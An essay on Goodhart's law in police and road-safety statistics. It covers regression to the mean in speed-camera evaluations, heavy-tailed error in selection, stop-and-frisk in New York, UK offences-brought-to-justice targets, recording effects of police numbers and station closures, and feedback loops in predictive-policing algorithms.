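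The headline figure in the official four-year evaluation of 2005 was again large, a 42 per cent reduction in people killed or seriously injured (Local Transport Today, *Cameras 'do save lives'*, 2010). This time an appendix corrected the figures for 216 urban sites, and Allsop reproduces the results.

| Sites | Accidents counted | Fall after allowing for trend | Fall after also allowing for regression to the mean | Source |
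|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 fixed cameras | All injury | 30% | 25% | Mountain and colleagues |
| 62 fixed cameras | Fatal and serious | 29% | 11% | Mountain and colleagues |
| 52 fixed urban sites | Fatal and serious | 38.9% | 23.5% | Allsop |
| 164 mobile urban sites | Fatal and serious | 51.6% | 17.6% | Allsop |

Allsop thinks the appendix overcorrects. It compares camera sites with all roads of similar traffic and layout, but engineers and police officers had picked the camera sites partly for their history of speeding crashes. These sites probably had a higher normal accident rate than the average road, in which case less of the peak was luck. The criticism is fair and applies to any correction of this kind, because the size of the correction depends on which mean the analyst expects the figures to return to.

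Allsop also checked for regression without choosing a mean. Some partnerships gave him figures for the three years before the baseline period. The baseline period itself overlapped in many cases with the years used to select the sites. The partnerships had counted 757 serious cases in the earlier three years. The national trend should have reduced that to about 681, but the baseline total was 910. On these figures, which Allsop says are not representative, about a quarter of the baseline total was a temporary peak.

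Allsop judged in 2010 that fixed urban cameras reduced deaths and serious injuries by 35 to 40 per cent, and mobile urban ones by 15 to 30 per cent. In later work on nine areas, he estimated a 27 per cent reduction in fatal and serious collisions, then lowered it to 22 per cent after changing his assumption about which years had determined the choice of sites, according to Local Transport Today's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*. Cameras very probably save lives, though perhaps only about half as many as the first headlines implied. They still look worth the money, since Allsop estimated benefits at about 2.3 times costs for the year to March 2004.

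Officials kept making the uncorrected comparison for years. Transport Scotland acknowledged that its bulletins, which began in 2010 and covered more than 400 camera sites, had not adjusted for trend or regression to the mean.

Police funding can go wrong in the same way. If a district's crime count rises from 200 to 240, with the same spreads as before, the formula attributes 4 percentage points of the 20 per cent rise to a true increase and 16 to noise. About half of the noise is there because the first year was unusually low, and half because the second was unusually high. The best guess for the third year is therefore about 224, if nothing else changes. A funder that responded to the rise with a special grant would then see crime drop by about 7 per cent even if the grant had no effect, and would naturally credit the grant.

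### When choosing higher scores stops helping

With normally distributed noise, a higher score always means a higher value of the goal on average, but the goal rises by less than the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that this relationship depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become improbable. They keep the model $M = G + \text{error}$, with the error independent of the goal, select a smaller and smaller top fraction by $M$, and calculate how $G$ changes.

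If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the funder will still be disappointed despite their correlation with the score, but the expected goal keeps rising as the funder raises the minimum score. If the goal has a ceiling and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail than the normal, the expected goal rises for a while and then stays flat. Raising the minimum score further is then useless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law.

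In the strong form, selecting harder does harm. This happens when the goal has a ceiling and the error follows a power law, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. As the bar rises, the expected value of the goal among those selected first rises, then falls back to the average of the whole group before selection. Almost every candidate that clears a very high bar does so because of a huge error, and huge errors are as common among bad candidates as good ones. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, this decline doesn't occur, because extreme scores then mostly come from extreme achievement.

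In a made-up example, a funder ranks 1,000 large districts by their fall in recorded crime. True changes average zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and counting noise adds only 1.4 points, but a computer fault has lost half of last year's records in five districts chosen at random. Those five will rank highest, with recorded falls of about 50 per cent. If the funder rewards the top fifty districts, their true falls will average about 9 per cent, but if it rewards only the top five, the average will be zero, the same as it would expect from choosing districts at random.

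The problem is worse if the error depends on the goal. Badly run departments may be more likely to lose records, in which case the top five would be worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with this kind of dependence, the expected value of the goal can fall without limit, even if the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study the dependence between goal and error more closely and define some of the terms differently. They call an outcome benign if the score loses its correlation with the goal among the selected but the expected value of the goal still approaches its maximum, as in the normal case. They reserve "strong" for cases where selection drives the goal to its minimum, so the power-law case above, which ends at the average, counts as weak. In their example of the strong form, large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal, and the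 goal falls to its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail. A heavy tail is therefore a warning sign, but it does not determine how much harm selection does when goal and error are linked.

Neither paper examines crime data. The ordinary luck in a count of thousands of crimes has a light tail, so choosing the districts with the biggest falls should usually do some good. Lost files, new computer systems and percentage changes in tiny counts are more likely to produce the extreme errors that make the very top of a table untrustworthy.

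### Whether this is Goodhart's law at all

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to Garrabrant's original post, argues that regressional Goodhart "isn't Goodhart". Its example is height in basketball. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest person is not the best player. Someone who picks a team by height will be disappointed, but only because height was always an imperfect measure, not because it has become a worse one or any regularity has collapsed. On this view the shortfall is ordinary selection error, and including it reduces the law to little more than the claim that people cannot perfectly optimise what they cannot perfectly measure.

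The algebra supports much of this. In the normal model, $k$ is the same at every score, so a funder that knew $k$ could have predicted the whole shortfall before acting. The effect can also occur without anyone responding to the target, whereas Goodhart's banks and Campbell's police officers did respond.

In his reply, Manheim pointed to his paper with Garrabrant, which links this form to the fact that the highest values of one quantity often don't coincide with the highest values of another correlated with it. The objector had already conceded that this is arguably unintuitive, and that a correlation usually weakens within a narrow range of scores. With the spreads used above, the correlation between recorded and true changes is 0.45 across all districts, but only about 0.18 among the 5 per cent with the best scores. The scores are therefore much less useful for ranking a funder's finalists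 than the overall correlation suggests. This counts as a collapse in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, although it is a poor fit for what Goodhart described in 1975.

The objection seems right about the history and about arithmetic being able to correct for regressional Goodhart, for instance by shrinking scores towards the mean before making awards. But an investigator who ignores random error will see cheating where there is none. Suppose a district's count falls from 200 to 160 in the year its commander is up for promotion, then rises to 176 the year after. With the spreads used here, this is the pattern we would expect from honest counting, even though it looks as if the commander hid crimes until the promotion came through.

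## Figures pushed beyond their normal range: extremal Goodhart

A funder could misread its figures even after removing all the effects of chance. People usually learn what a metric means from ordinary values, such as a few thousand police stops a year, but pressure can push the metric to values nobody has seen before. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the metric's earlier link with the goal can then fail.

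### A curve that looks straight, and a real break

In the version called model insufficiency, the true relationship stays the same, but the funder's model of it is too simple. It leaves out terms that hardly matter at ordinary values but dominate at extreme ones.

Suppose that $s$ thousand stops a year bring a city a net benefit, in some unit of harm prevented, of

$$B(s) = 20s - s^2$$

The first term is the good the stops do, and the second is the harm, which grows faster than the number of stops because officers run out of likely suspects and begin stopping people who have done nothing. At 2,000 stops the benefit is 36, an average of 18 per thousand. A funder who expects every thousand stops to bring 18 will predict a benefit of 360 from 20,000 stops, but the true benefit is 400 − 400, or zero. The benefit peaks at 100, with 10,000 stops, and every stop after that does more harm than good.

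Careful analysis of ordinary years would probably not reveal this. At 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 stops the benefits are 19, 36 and 51, and the best straight line through those points misses each by less than one unit. Any real measure of benefit would contain much more noise than that, which would hide the bend. The same line predicts a benefit of about 323 at 20,000 stops.

The other version is a change of regime, where the relationship itself differs on either side of some threshold $a$:

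$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. In policing, the threshold might be the point where residents become so angry about stops that they no longer help detectives. If each thousand stops adds 18 units of benefit, but exceeding 10,000 stops subtracts 100, then 10,000 stops yield 180 units and 11,000 yield only 98. A model that perfectly fit every year below 10,000 stops would not predict the drop.

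Manheim and Garrabrant use "extremal" for selection, as when a funder picks the districts with the most stops. A chief who orders more stops is intervening, which they treat as causal Goodhart, though they note that the same mistakes can cause both kinds. Real cases tend to mix selection and intervention.

A total can also become a worse guide to value simply because it starts to include different people. If officers make 1,000 stops worth 18 units and then add 1,000 worth nothing, the average value halves, but the first 1,000 are worth as much as before. A funder can deal with this by counting the two kinds of stop separately, but that would not help if the original stops had lost their value.

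### New York's stops

American police may stop someone they reasonably suspect of a crime, and frisk anyone they believe is armed. In New York City, recorded stops rose from 160,851 in 2003 to about 685,000 in 2011, according to *Police stops to reduce crime*, a systematic review. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group that opposes the practice, counted a 93 per cent fall over the next three years. A federal lawsuit, *Floyd v. City of New York*, had challenged the stops as unconstitutional.

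Many of the stops took place under Operation Impact. In 2003 the department sent about 1,500 new officers, roughly two-thirds of its academy graduates, to 24 high-crime "impact zones" and encouraged them to stop people. *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests in New York City* (MacDonald, Fagan and Geller, 2016) compared small areas that became zones with other areas in the same precincts, month by month from 2004 to 2012. Reported crime in the zones was about 12 per cent lower than expected from the comparison.

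They then divided the stops by the reasons officers had ticked on the form. In "probable cause" stops, the officer reported something specific, such as an apparent drug deal or a person casing a building. "General suspicion" stops were based only on signs such as furtive movements or a suspicious bulge. In the zones, each extra probable-cause stop was associated with about 1 per cent less crime in that area that month. General-suspicion stops, which were 50 per cent more common, had no consistent link with crime.

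Even the useful stops had little effect. MacDonald and colleagues calculate that 100 probable-cause stops a month would be associated with about three fewer crimes in an area that averaged five. But the average zone area had only about four such stops a month, so the estimate depends on the hundredth stop having the same proportional effect as the fourth. Extremal Goodhart makes that extrapolation risky. The overall fall in crime is also less certain than the headline result suggests. When the analysis allowed for fixed differences between individual areas, the fall in total crime shrank and was no longer statistically significant, though the falls in robbery, assault and burglary remained.

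The collapse in stops after the lawsuit is a better test of what the extra stops had achieved. *Stopped by the Police* (Tebes and Fagan, 2022) gives the averages for the years before and after. The last row of the table shows the products of those figures.

| New York City | 2006–2011 | 2014–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded stops a year | 546,745 | 19,001 |
| Stops that led to an arrest | 5.8% | 24% |
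| Stops that uncovered a gun | 0.13% | 1.91% |
| Guns found a year | about 710 | about 360 |

On these figures, police found about 350 extra guns a year by making an extra 528,000 stops, or one gun for every 1,500 extra stops. In the stops that remained, they found one gun for every 52. The number of guns found rose more slowly as stops increased, as in the worked example.

Missing reports could exaggerate the contrast. ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a study for the court that oversees the department, found that officers had filed no report for 23 per cent of the people they stopped. If officers are more likely to skip the form when they find nothing, the later success rates are too high. But missing reports could explain the whole difference in gun finds only if officers had left more than nine in ten stops unrecorded.

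Tebes and Fagan also checked whether crime rose, by comparing neighbourhoods that had similar crime rates before the reform but very different numbers of stops, so that one group lost about twice as many stops as the other. Over five years, serious crime did not rise faster in the group that lost more. Their estimate rules out an extra rise of more than 1.5 per cent in felonies and violent misdemeanours. In the impact zones, which had received more officers as well as more stops, the same crimes had fallen by 8 per cent by the third year. Since the lawsuit hardly changed where officers worked, Tebes and Fagan conclude that the presence of officers deters serious crime and the number of stops does not.

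They also estimate that the reform kept about 660 students a year from leaving high school early, an effect that even a perfectly accurate crime count would not measure.

So the New York evidence shows a change in who was stopped much more clearly than it shows a breakdown in the relationship between stops and crime. As the number of stops grew, officers stopped more people they had little reason to suspect. Neither study measured what the first few thousand stops achieved, so there may never have been much of a relationship between stops and serious crime.

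It is also unclear what counts as extreme. New York averaged about 6,600 stops per 100,000 residents before the reform. Tebes and Fagan put Philadelphia's average at about 9,000 in 2014–2019. *Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) found that stop rates in 16 American cities differed by a factor of almost 100, far more than police numbers, funding or crime did. A rate far outside one city's experience can therefore be routine in another. A funder that compared cities might have noticed sooner how little crime seemed to depend on stops.

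*NYPD Stop-and-Frisks Soared in 2024* (Venkat, 2025) reports that New York police recorded 25,386 stops that year, up 50 per cent and the most since 2014. Vital City, a New York policy journal, describes a zone strategy launched in 2023 that has grown to cover twice the area of Operation Impact. The NYCLU argues that the earlier collapse in stops, during which murders and shootings fell, disproved the case for more of them. The collapse did show that the city could do without half a million stops, but using evidence from 2011 to judge a rise from 17,000 to 25,000 means extrapolating in the other direction, from high numbers of stops to low ones.

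### Offences brought to justice in England and Wales

In 2002 the British government set a target of 1.2 million "offences brought to justice" a year, to close the gap between the number of crimes and the number of offenders who faced any consequence. The *2004 Spending Review PSAs* (2004), the Treasury's list of departmental targets, raised it to 1.25 million by 2007–08. The Home Office's *Autumn Performance Report* (2008) gave a final figure of 1.446 million, well above the target.

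*Ten years of criminal justice under Labour* (2007), published by the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, shows that convictions fell from 737,000 in the year to March 1999 to 707,000 in the year to March 2006. The total kept growing because it also included several lesser outcomes, all of which were increasing.

| Outcome other than conviction | Year to March 2005 | Year to March 2006 |
|---|---|---|
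| Cautions | 268,000 | 327,000 |
| Other offences an offender admitted in court | 106,000 | 117,000 |
| Penalty notices for disorder | 49,000 | 110,000 |
| Formal warnings for cannabis possession | 39,000 | 66,000 |

Until March 2004, convictions consistently made up just under 70 per cent of offences brought to justice. Anyone relying on that share would have expected more than 900,000 convictions from the 1.327 million offences brought to justice in the year to March 2006, but the actual share was 53 per cent. In the year to March 2008, cannabis warnings alone made up 7.1 per cent of the total, or about 103,000, according to a summary of a parliamentary committee's report on policing (UK Parliament, 2008). The committee concluded that targets were leading police to concentrate on trivial offences.

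The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, had faced the same complaint in the Commons that February, when Lewis asked her whether police targets gave equal weight to minor and serious crimes (Lewis, 2008, *Home Affairs*). Smith said she did not believe they ever had, but acknowledged the concerns about this target. The government may have weighted offences when it assessed individual forces, but the national target was a plain count, in which a cannabis warning and a murder conviction each added one.

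*The Review of Policing* (Flanagan, 2008), commissioned by the Home Secretary and written by Sir Ronnie Flanagan, the chief inspector of police forces, described what this did to police work. Flanagan found that poor judgement, combined with the way forces managed performance, encouraged officers "to criminalise people for behaviour which may have caused offence". Victims were often unhappy because they had wanted help with a problem and got a criminal case. He traced part of the trouble to the list of offences that police must report to the Home Office. Additions to the list in 1998 had brought in about 720,000 more offences in 2006–07, and national or local targets often covered the offences on it.

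Flanagan also described two conflicting targets. Police needed more solved cases, while prosecutors were marked down when a case they had charged ended without a conviction. Prosecutors therefore asked for more evidence than they needed and delayed charges. Flanagan credited performance management with helping to bring about real improvements, but he wanted the government to make sure that the offences-brought-to-justice targets did not return. He based his conclusion about criminalising minor behaviour on examples he collected, which do not show how common the practice was.

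In *Intelligent Policing*, Guilfoyle gives an example from his own experience as a police officer. Someone shouting drunken abuse in the street could be arrested for either a public order offence or being drunk and disorderly. Both could lead to a night in the cells and an £80 penalty, but only the public order offence counted as a recorded crime. Officers therefore had a reason to choose the public order offence when under pressure to solve more crimes, and drunk and disorderly when under pressure to reduce crime.

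Children were especially easy to count, because they tend to break the law in public. Sutherland, Disley and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of trends in first time entrants to the youth justice system*, found that the number of 10- to 17-year-olds receiving a first caution, conviction or similar sanction peaked at 110,784 in 2006–07 and fell to 20,544 by 2014–15. They think the target was an important cause of the rise. The government refocused the target on serious offences in April 2008, but the fall had begun the year before, so the change cannot fully explain it. Police may have anticipated the change, and youth crime may have been falling anyway. Children who entered the system in 2012–13 were older on average than those who entered in 2003–04 and more likely to have committed a serious offence, as one would expect if police had stopped bringing in minor cases.

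This is a fairly pure case of a change in who was counted. The government had added penalty notices and cannabis warnings to the definition in 2004, so the total became a weaker guide to convictions partly because of the new counting rule, regardless of the total's size. Nothing here suggests that a conviction became less valuable. A minister could fairly reply that a penalty notice for a drunken brawl is better than no response at all. That would justify publishing a separate count of penalty notices, but with a single total, penalty notices could substitute for convictions.

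### Immigration arrests in the United States

The American push for more immigration arrests in 2025–26, by federal agents and local police under 287(g) agreements, raises the same question. If the goal is public safety, the obvious check is how many of those arrested had criminal convictions.

The share of arrested people who have convictions can mislead on its own, because it can fall while their number rises. Suppose agents arrest 1,000 people a month, 600 of them with convictions, and then triple their arrests to 3,000, of whom 900 have convictions. The share has halved, from 60 per cent to 30, but agents are catching 300 more convicted people a month. If the number with convictions had instead dropped to 500, because agents had given up slow searches for particular offenders in favour of quick arrests, then more arrests would have meant less of what the funder wanted.

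Arrest totals are consistent with either account. So are the Texas sheriff's traffic arrests, since a driver with a broken tail light may or may not have a record. The share of arrestees counted as criminals also depends on the definition used. An official who counts pending charges as well as convictions will get a higher share from the same arrests than a critic who counts only convictions for violent crime. And if the government's goal is to remove anyone in the country illegally, arresting people without convictions serves that goal, so a falling share doesn't indicate failure.

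## Police activity that changes the count: causal Goodhart

When the police change how they work, the burglary count can change as well as the arrest count, even if burglars carry on as before. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this effect, called causal Goodhart, with builders who use wind-speed data to decide where to put windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. Even if the data were accurate and the builders understood wind, the windmills make the old figures wrong.

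### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by what the funder acts on.

In the first case, the metric and the goal share a cause. Suppose heavy drinking leads both to street fights, which police usually record, and to assaults at home, which they usually don't. The count of street fights is then a rough guide to violence at home. If the government raises the price of alcohol, both kinds of violence may fall, but a larger share of the remaining street fights will have other causes, such as gang disputes, so the count will be a worse guide to violence at home.

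The funder can also act on a step between the goal and the metric. Thefts lead to reports, which lead to the count. If a force takes theft reports only at a desk that can handle 20 people a day, and there is always a queue, it will record 20 thefts a day however many occur.

In the third case, the funder changes the metric itself. A ministry that adds minor assaults to its list of violent crimes raises the total even if the number of assaults stays the same. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores. If someone else is judging the teacher by those scores, Manheim and Garrabrant treat the case as adversarial Goodhart, which also covers a commander who falsifies crime reports.

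Hiring police officers can fit more than one of these cases. Extra officers may lower the count by preventing crimes, but they may also raise it by making victims more willing to report crimes and giving the force more time to record them.

### Better service and a higher count

Recorded crime equals true crime × share reported × share recorded, so the second effect can easily outweigh the first. In this invented example, a city starts with 10,000 crimes a year, and its police service then gets either better or worse.

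| | True crimes | Share reported | Share recorded | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 40% | 80% | 3,200 |
| After the service improves | 9,000 | 48% | 90% | 3,888 |
| After the service gets worse | 11,000 | 32% | 75% | 2,640 |

With the better service, crime falls by 10 per cent but recorded crime rises by 21.5 per cent. True crime would have to fall by 26 per cent, to about 7,400, for the count to stay at 3,200 at the new rates of reporting and recording. With the worse service, crime rises by 10 per cent but recorded crime falls by 17.5 per cent.

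Something like the last row seems to have happened in London. Between 2008 and 2018 the Metropolitan Police cut its stations from 160 to 45 to save money, but kept the number of front-line officers roughly stable. *Police Infrastructure, Police Performance, and Crime* (Facchetti, 2025) compared small areas that ended up further from a station with areas that did not, before and after the closures, allowing for the number of officers at the nearest station. Assaults and murders rose by about 9 per cent in areas whose nearest station had closed. Recorded thefts fell by 7 per cent, which on its own would suggest that closing stations reduces theft, and recorded property crime other than burglary fell by 3 per cent. Yet a victimisation survey showed more people becoming victims.

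The survey evidence on reporting is weak. A 10 per cent increase in distance was associated with a statistically insignificant 1.6 per cent drop in the reporting rate. Facchetti's best estimate is that true property crime rose by about 1.5 per cent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 57 per cent to a rise of 29 per cent. The pattern across offences is more persuasive evidence that reporting fell. Recorded burglary rose, as we would expect if victims still had to report it to claim on their insurance. Police records of anti-social behaviour, which depend entirely on calls from the public, fell even though more survey respondents said they had experienced it.

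The police had argued that closures would hardly affect reporting, because only 8 per cent of people who reported crimes in 2011 did so in person. On that figure, losing the counter could by itself explain a 7 per cent fall in recorded thefts only if nearly all of those people stopped reporting. Facchetti also found that residents lost confidence in the police, which could have discouraged people from reporting by telephone.

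### Police numbers and the share of crime recorded

Economists who study whether police reduce crime face the same problem. *Police numbers and crime rates* (Bradford, 2011) reviewed 13 studies and concluded that 10 per cent more officers meant roughly 3 per cent less property crime, with weaker evidence for violent crime. Most of the studies used recorded crime. If extra officers also increase reporting, those studies understate how much crime the officers prevent.

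Levitt (1998), in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, tried to measure this effect with three sets of American data.

The first came from victimisation surveys in 26 large cities in the early 1970s, which Levitt matched with the number of officers per resident. Cities with more police generally had higher reporting rates, but after allowing for the victimisation rate and the characteristics of the victims, the relationship was statistically significant only for robbery. Even the largest estimate, for household theft, was small. It implied that 10 per cent more officers would raise reporting from 26.0 to 26.4 per cent.

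The second was the national survey for 1973 to 1991, which had over 300,000 incidents but didn't identify the victim's city, so Levitt had to use the average police strength of cities of similar size. The estimates were slightly larger but not statistically significant.

The third method used police records from 59 cities. Police learn of almost every murder, so if extra officers lead to more of the other crimes being recorded, the ratio of those crimes to murders should rise with police numbers. The ratio rose for rape, assault, robbery and burglary, but not for car theft, which owners already report to claim insurance. This method assumes that extra police reduce murder and other crimes by the same proportion. If they are better at preventing murder, the ratio will rise even if reporting doesn't.

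Levitt's median estimate was an elasticity of 0.12, meaning that 10 per cent more officers raise reporting by about 1.2 per cent. In a typical large city, each additional officer would lead to about five more reports of serious crime. Of the 30 estimates in the paper, 28 were positive, though only nine were significant. Many of the 30 come from the same data analysed with different controls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 30 independent estimates would be. Still, the three methods have different weaknesses and gave similar answers, so the effect is probably real and fairly small. If it applies to Bradford's figure, officers who cut recorded property crime by 3 per cent would have cut actual property crime by about 4 per cent.

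Adding arrest rates to the analysis barely changed the results for the 26 cities. Victims seem to have reported more crime because officers were available, not because they thought the police were more likely to catch someone.

Levitt's estimates were largest with the third method, the only one that also picks up changes in what police record. He suspected that more diligent recording was an important part of the explanation, and later evidence from England and Wales supports him. In *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, Vollaard and Hamed (2012) estimated the effect of police numbers in the same 21 areas in 2001–8 twice, once using recorded crime and once using the British Crime Survey, the national victimisation survey. The two estimates were similar for property crime but differed for violent crime, where Vollaard and Hamed call the bias from using recorded crime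 large. More police reduced violence but also increased the share of it that was recorded, which hid much of the reduction.

In an earlier version, *The Effect of Police on Recorded Crime vs. The Effect of Police* (2009), Vollaard and Hamed explain how they accounted for governments sending more police to places with more crime. They modelled the national police funding formula and used the gap between the number of officers it predicted and the number an area had. They traced the bias to how police recorded violence, not to how often the public reported it. Forces were adopting the 2002 recording standard in those years, and those with more staff may have adopted it faster, so the bias could be smaller at other times.

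Bradford thought it made sense that police had less effect on violence than on property crime, since people often commit violence on impulse or in private. Vollaard and Hamed's comparison suggests that the difference came at least partly from the crime records. However, Chalfin and McCrary (2013), in *The Effect of Police on Crime*, found that police in American cities reduced violent crime more than property crime, and argued that poor data on the number of officers had been a bigger obstacle to good estimates.

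### When patrols follow the records

If a chief sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime, and the patrols record the crimes they find there, the records will seem to confirm that the chief chose well. Software can automate the cycle. The best-known example is PredPol, an American system that the Los Angeles police used, which borrows its mathematics from earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the rate of crime in area $r$ at time $t$ as

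$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t - t_i)}$$

where $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate and each earlier incident, at time $t_i$, adds a boost that fades away. $\theta$ sets the size of the boost and $\omega$ how fast it fades. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a good objection to the analogy: seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens. Police officers detect crime mainly where somebody has sent them.

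Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in 2016 with drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran PredPol's algorithm on the city's past drug-crime records, simulated the crimes that the resulting patrols would find, and compared its predictions with estimates of drug use based on public health data. The algorithm kept selecting the same neighbourhoods for patrols, and its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

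In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained the result with an urn of coloured balls. In their example, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B.

1. The urn starts with a red ball for each past crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B.
2. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer goes to A if it is red and to B if it is black.
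3. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck, and that level averages 60 per cent. The officer never learns that the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, because the extra crimes found in A come from the extra visits.

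Ensign and colleagues prove that if the officer has an 11 per cent chance of finding a crime on each visit to A and a 10 per cent chance in B, A eventually gets all the patrols. A fair division, which they define as patrols in proportion to crime, would give A 52.4 per cent. But if the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, A would need about three trillion balls before it got 90 per cent of the patrols, so a real police department with rates this close would never send every patrol to A.

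The process can move much faster if crime rates differ more and old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated both, using the Oakland data. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had seven. Estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area, so patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have spent 61 per cent of their time there. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn model was assigning all police time to that area.

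They also proposed a correction. If police spend 90 per cent of their time in A, the department should discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. This cancels the effect of the extra visits. In their simulations, both the urn and PredPol moved towards the right division of police time. The correction assumes that officers discover crimes in proportion to how many there are, which may not hold if they treat people differently in different neighbourhoods.

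### Reports made by victims

Victims and witnesses, rather than patrols, report most recorded crime. They make about 80 per cent of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6 per cent, according to figures cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). A burglary victim, for example, can call the police even if no patrol has visited the neighbourhood for weeks.

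Ensign and colleagues included such reports in a second version of the urn. Let $w$ be the weight on crimes that police discover and $1 - w$ the weight on crimes that residents report, and assume that both reflect the true crime rates, $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$. A's long-run share of patrols, $x$, then satisfies

$$x = \frac{\lambda_A(1 - w + wx)}{\lambda_A(1 - w + wx) + \lambda_B(1 - wx)}$$

When only discovered crimes count, $w$ is 1 and A ends up with everything, as before. With equal weights, A's share is 53.6 per cent, compared with a fair share of 52.4. With a weight of 6 per cent on discovered crimes, the error is about a tenth of a percentage point. In this model, reports from residents remove nearly all of the distortion when crime rates are close, although, as Ensign and colleagues stress, they cannot remove it entirely. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime, which is close to the worst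 case because it rarely has a victim who calls the police.

Simulations of PredPol itself are less reassuring. Ensign and colleagues found that it seemed prone to runaway feedback even when it received many reports from residents. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. It treated the city's real crime records as the true pattern of crime and compared PredPol with two versions of ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever past crimes cluster. Residents reported 40 per cent of crimes in four of the study's eight settings and none in the other four.

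The mismatch between neighbourhoods' police numbers and their crime grew in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with hot-spot policing based on the past month, and in three with hot-spot policing based on a longer record. So the problem can arise without sophisticated software. PredPol was still the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, and usually the fairest on average.

The direction of the drift depended on which crimes the simulation used. PredPol shifted police towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used aggravated assaults, but mostly towards White ones when it used all crimes. Semsar and colleagues contrast the second result with the one from Oakland. The drift could also slow or reverse when the pattern of real crime changed.

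The best-known field evidence is a randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, which compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. It found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial didn't examine where police would be sent after years of feedback. The result also shows only that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, who may have had the same bias.

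Neither the urn model nor the Baltimore simulation accounts for patrols preventing crime, which is a serious omission. If Bradford's figure held for a single neighbourhood, doubling its police would cut recorded property crime by nearly a fifth, and an allocation based on those records would then move some of the officers elsewhere. Deterrence therefore counteracts the feedback loop for burglary and theft. It is less likely to do so for drug offences, where the count depends heavily on how hard officers look. In London, recorded drug offences fell in the areas that ended up further from a station.

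Victims' reports have a different weakness because victims are more likely to report crime in some places than in others. A simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, described by Semsar and colleagues, used victims' reports and included no feedback from patrols. It still predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom called the police. A department that relies on such reports can avoid a runaway feedback loop and still keep neglecting the same neighbourhoods.

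*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh, sensibly concentrates on serious offences, because police presence has less effect on whether they are reported.

### Paying by recorded crime

Suppose a government divides police money in proportion to recorded crime, and no force cheats. The city in the table whose service improved would get about a fifth more money after actual crime fell, and the city whose service got worse would lose about a sixth after actual crime rose. Rewarding forces for reducing the count would be no better, because it would penalise the first city and reward the second.

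Money can also create a loop of its own, because it pays for officers and officers affect the count. Let $s$ be the share of a force's budget that depends on recorded crime, and $\varepsilon$ the percentage change in recorded crime when the number of officers rises by 1 per cent. If officer numbers rise in line with the budget, a small initial rise in the count grows to roughly

$$\text{final rise} = \frac{\text{initial rise}}{1 - s\varepsilon}$$

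For a force that gets half its budget this way, a 10 per cent rise in property crime shrinks to 8.7 per cent because the extra officers prevent some crime (Bradford's figure makes $\varepsilon$ about −0.3). If the formula paid for drug offences, and doubling the number of officers doubled the number of offences found, $\varepsilon$ would be 1 and a 10 per cent rise would grow to 20 per cent. The force would have more money and more recorded drug crime, although drug use had not increased.

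The federal JAG formula largely avoids this loop, because it counts only serious violent crimes and provides a tiny share of police budgets. A larger grant based on violent crime would be affected by the bias that Vollaard and Hamed found. If a force hired officers and violence fell, its records would show only part of the fall. The force would then keep more of its grant than its remaining violence justified. If the government also set it a target for reducing recorded violence, it could miss the target even though it had made people safer.

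## Why agencies misreport: adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, people exploit the metric on purpose, either by falsifying records or by means that involve no false records. Luck and extra patrols can also distort a police figure, but without anyone meaning to mislead the funder.

### Exploiting a metric with and without lying

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial cases by whether the funder has offered a reward for the metric.

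If there is no reward, the agency may still want something and know which metric the funder will use. Suppose a ministry plans to fund the district with the largest recorded fall in burglary, and each police chief can nominate three districts. A chief who wants the money to go to a friend can nominate friends whose figures happen to contain flattering errors. The ministry's metric is

$$M_R = G_R + X$$

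where $G_R$ is the real fall in burglary and $X$ is the error. The chief selects districts by a different metric, $M_A = G_A \times X$, where $G_A$ is how much the chief wants that district to win. The ministry then picks the best of the nominees and believes it has rewarded a fall in burglary, although the chief has sent it only genuine records. Manheim and Garrabrant call this case Campbell's law.

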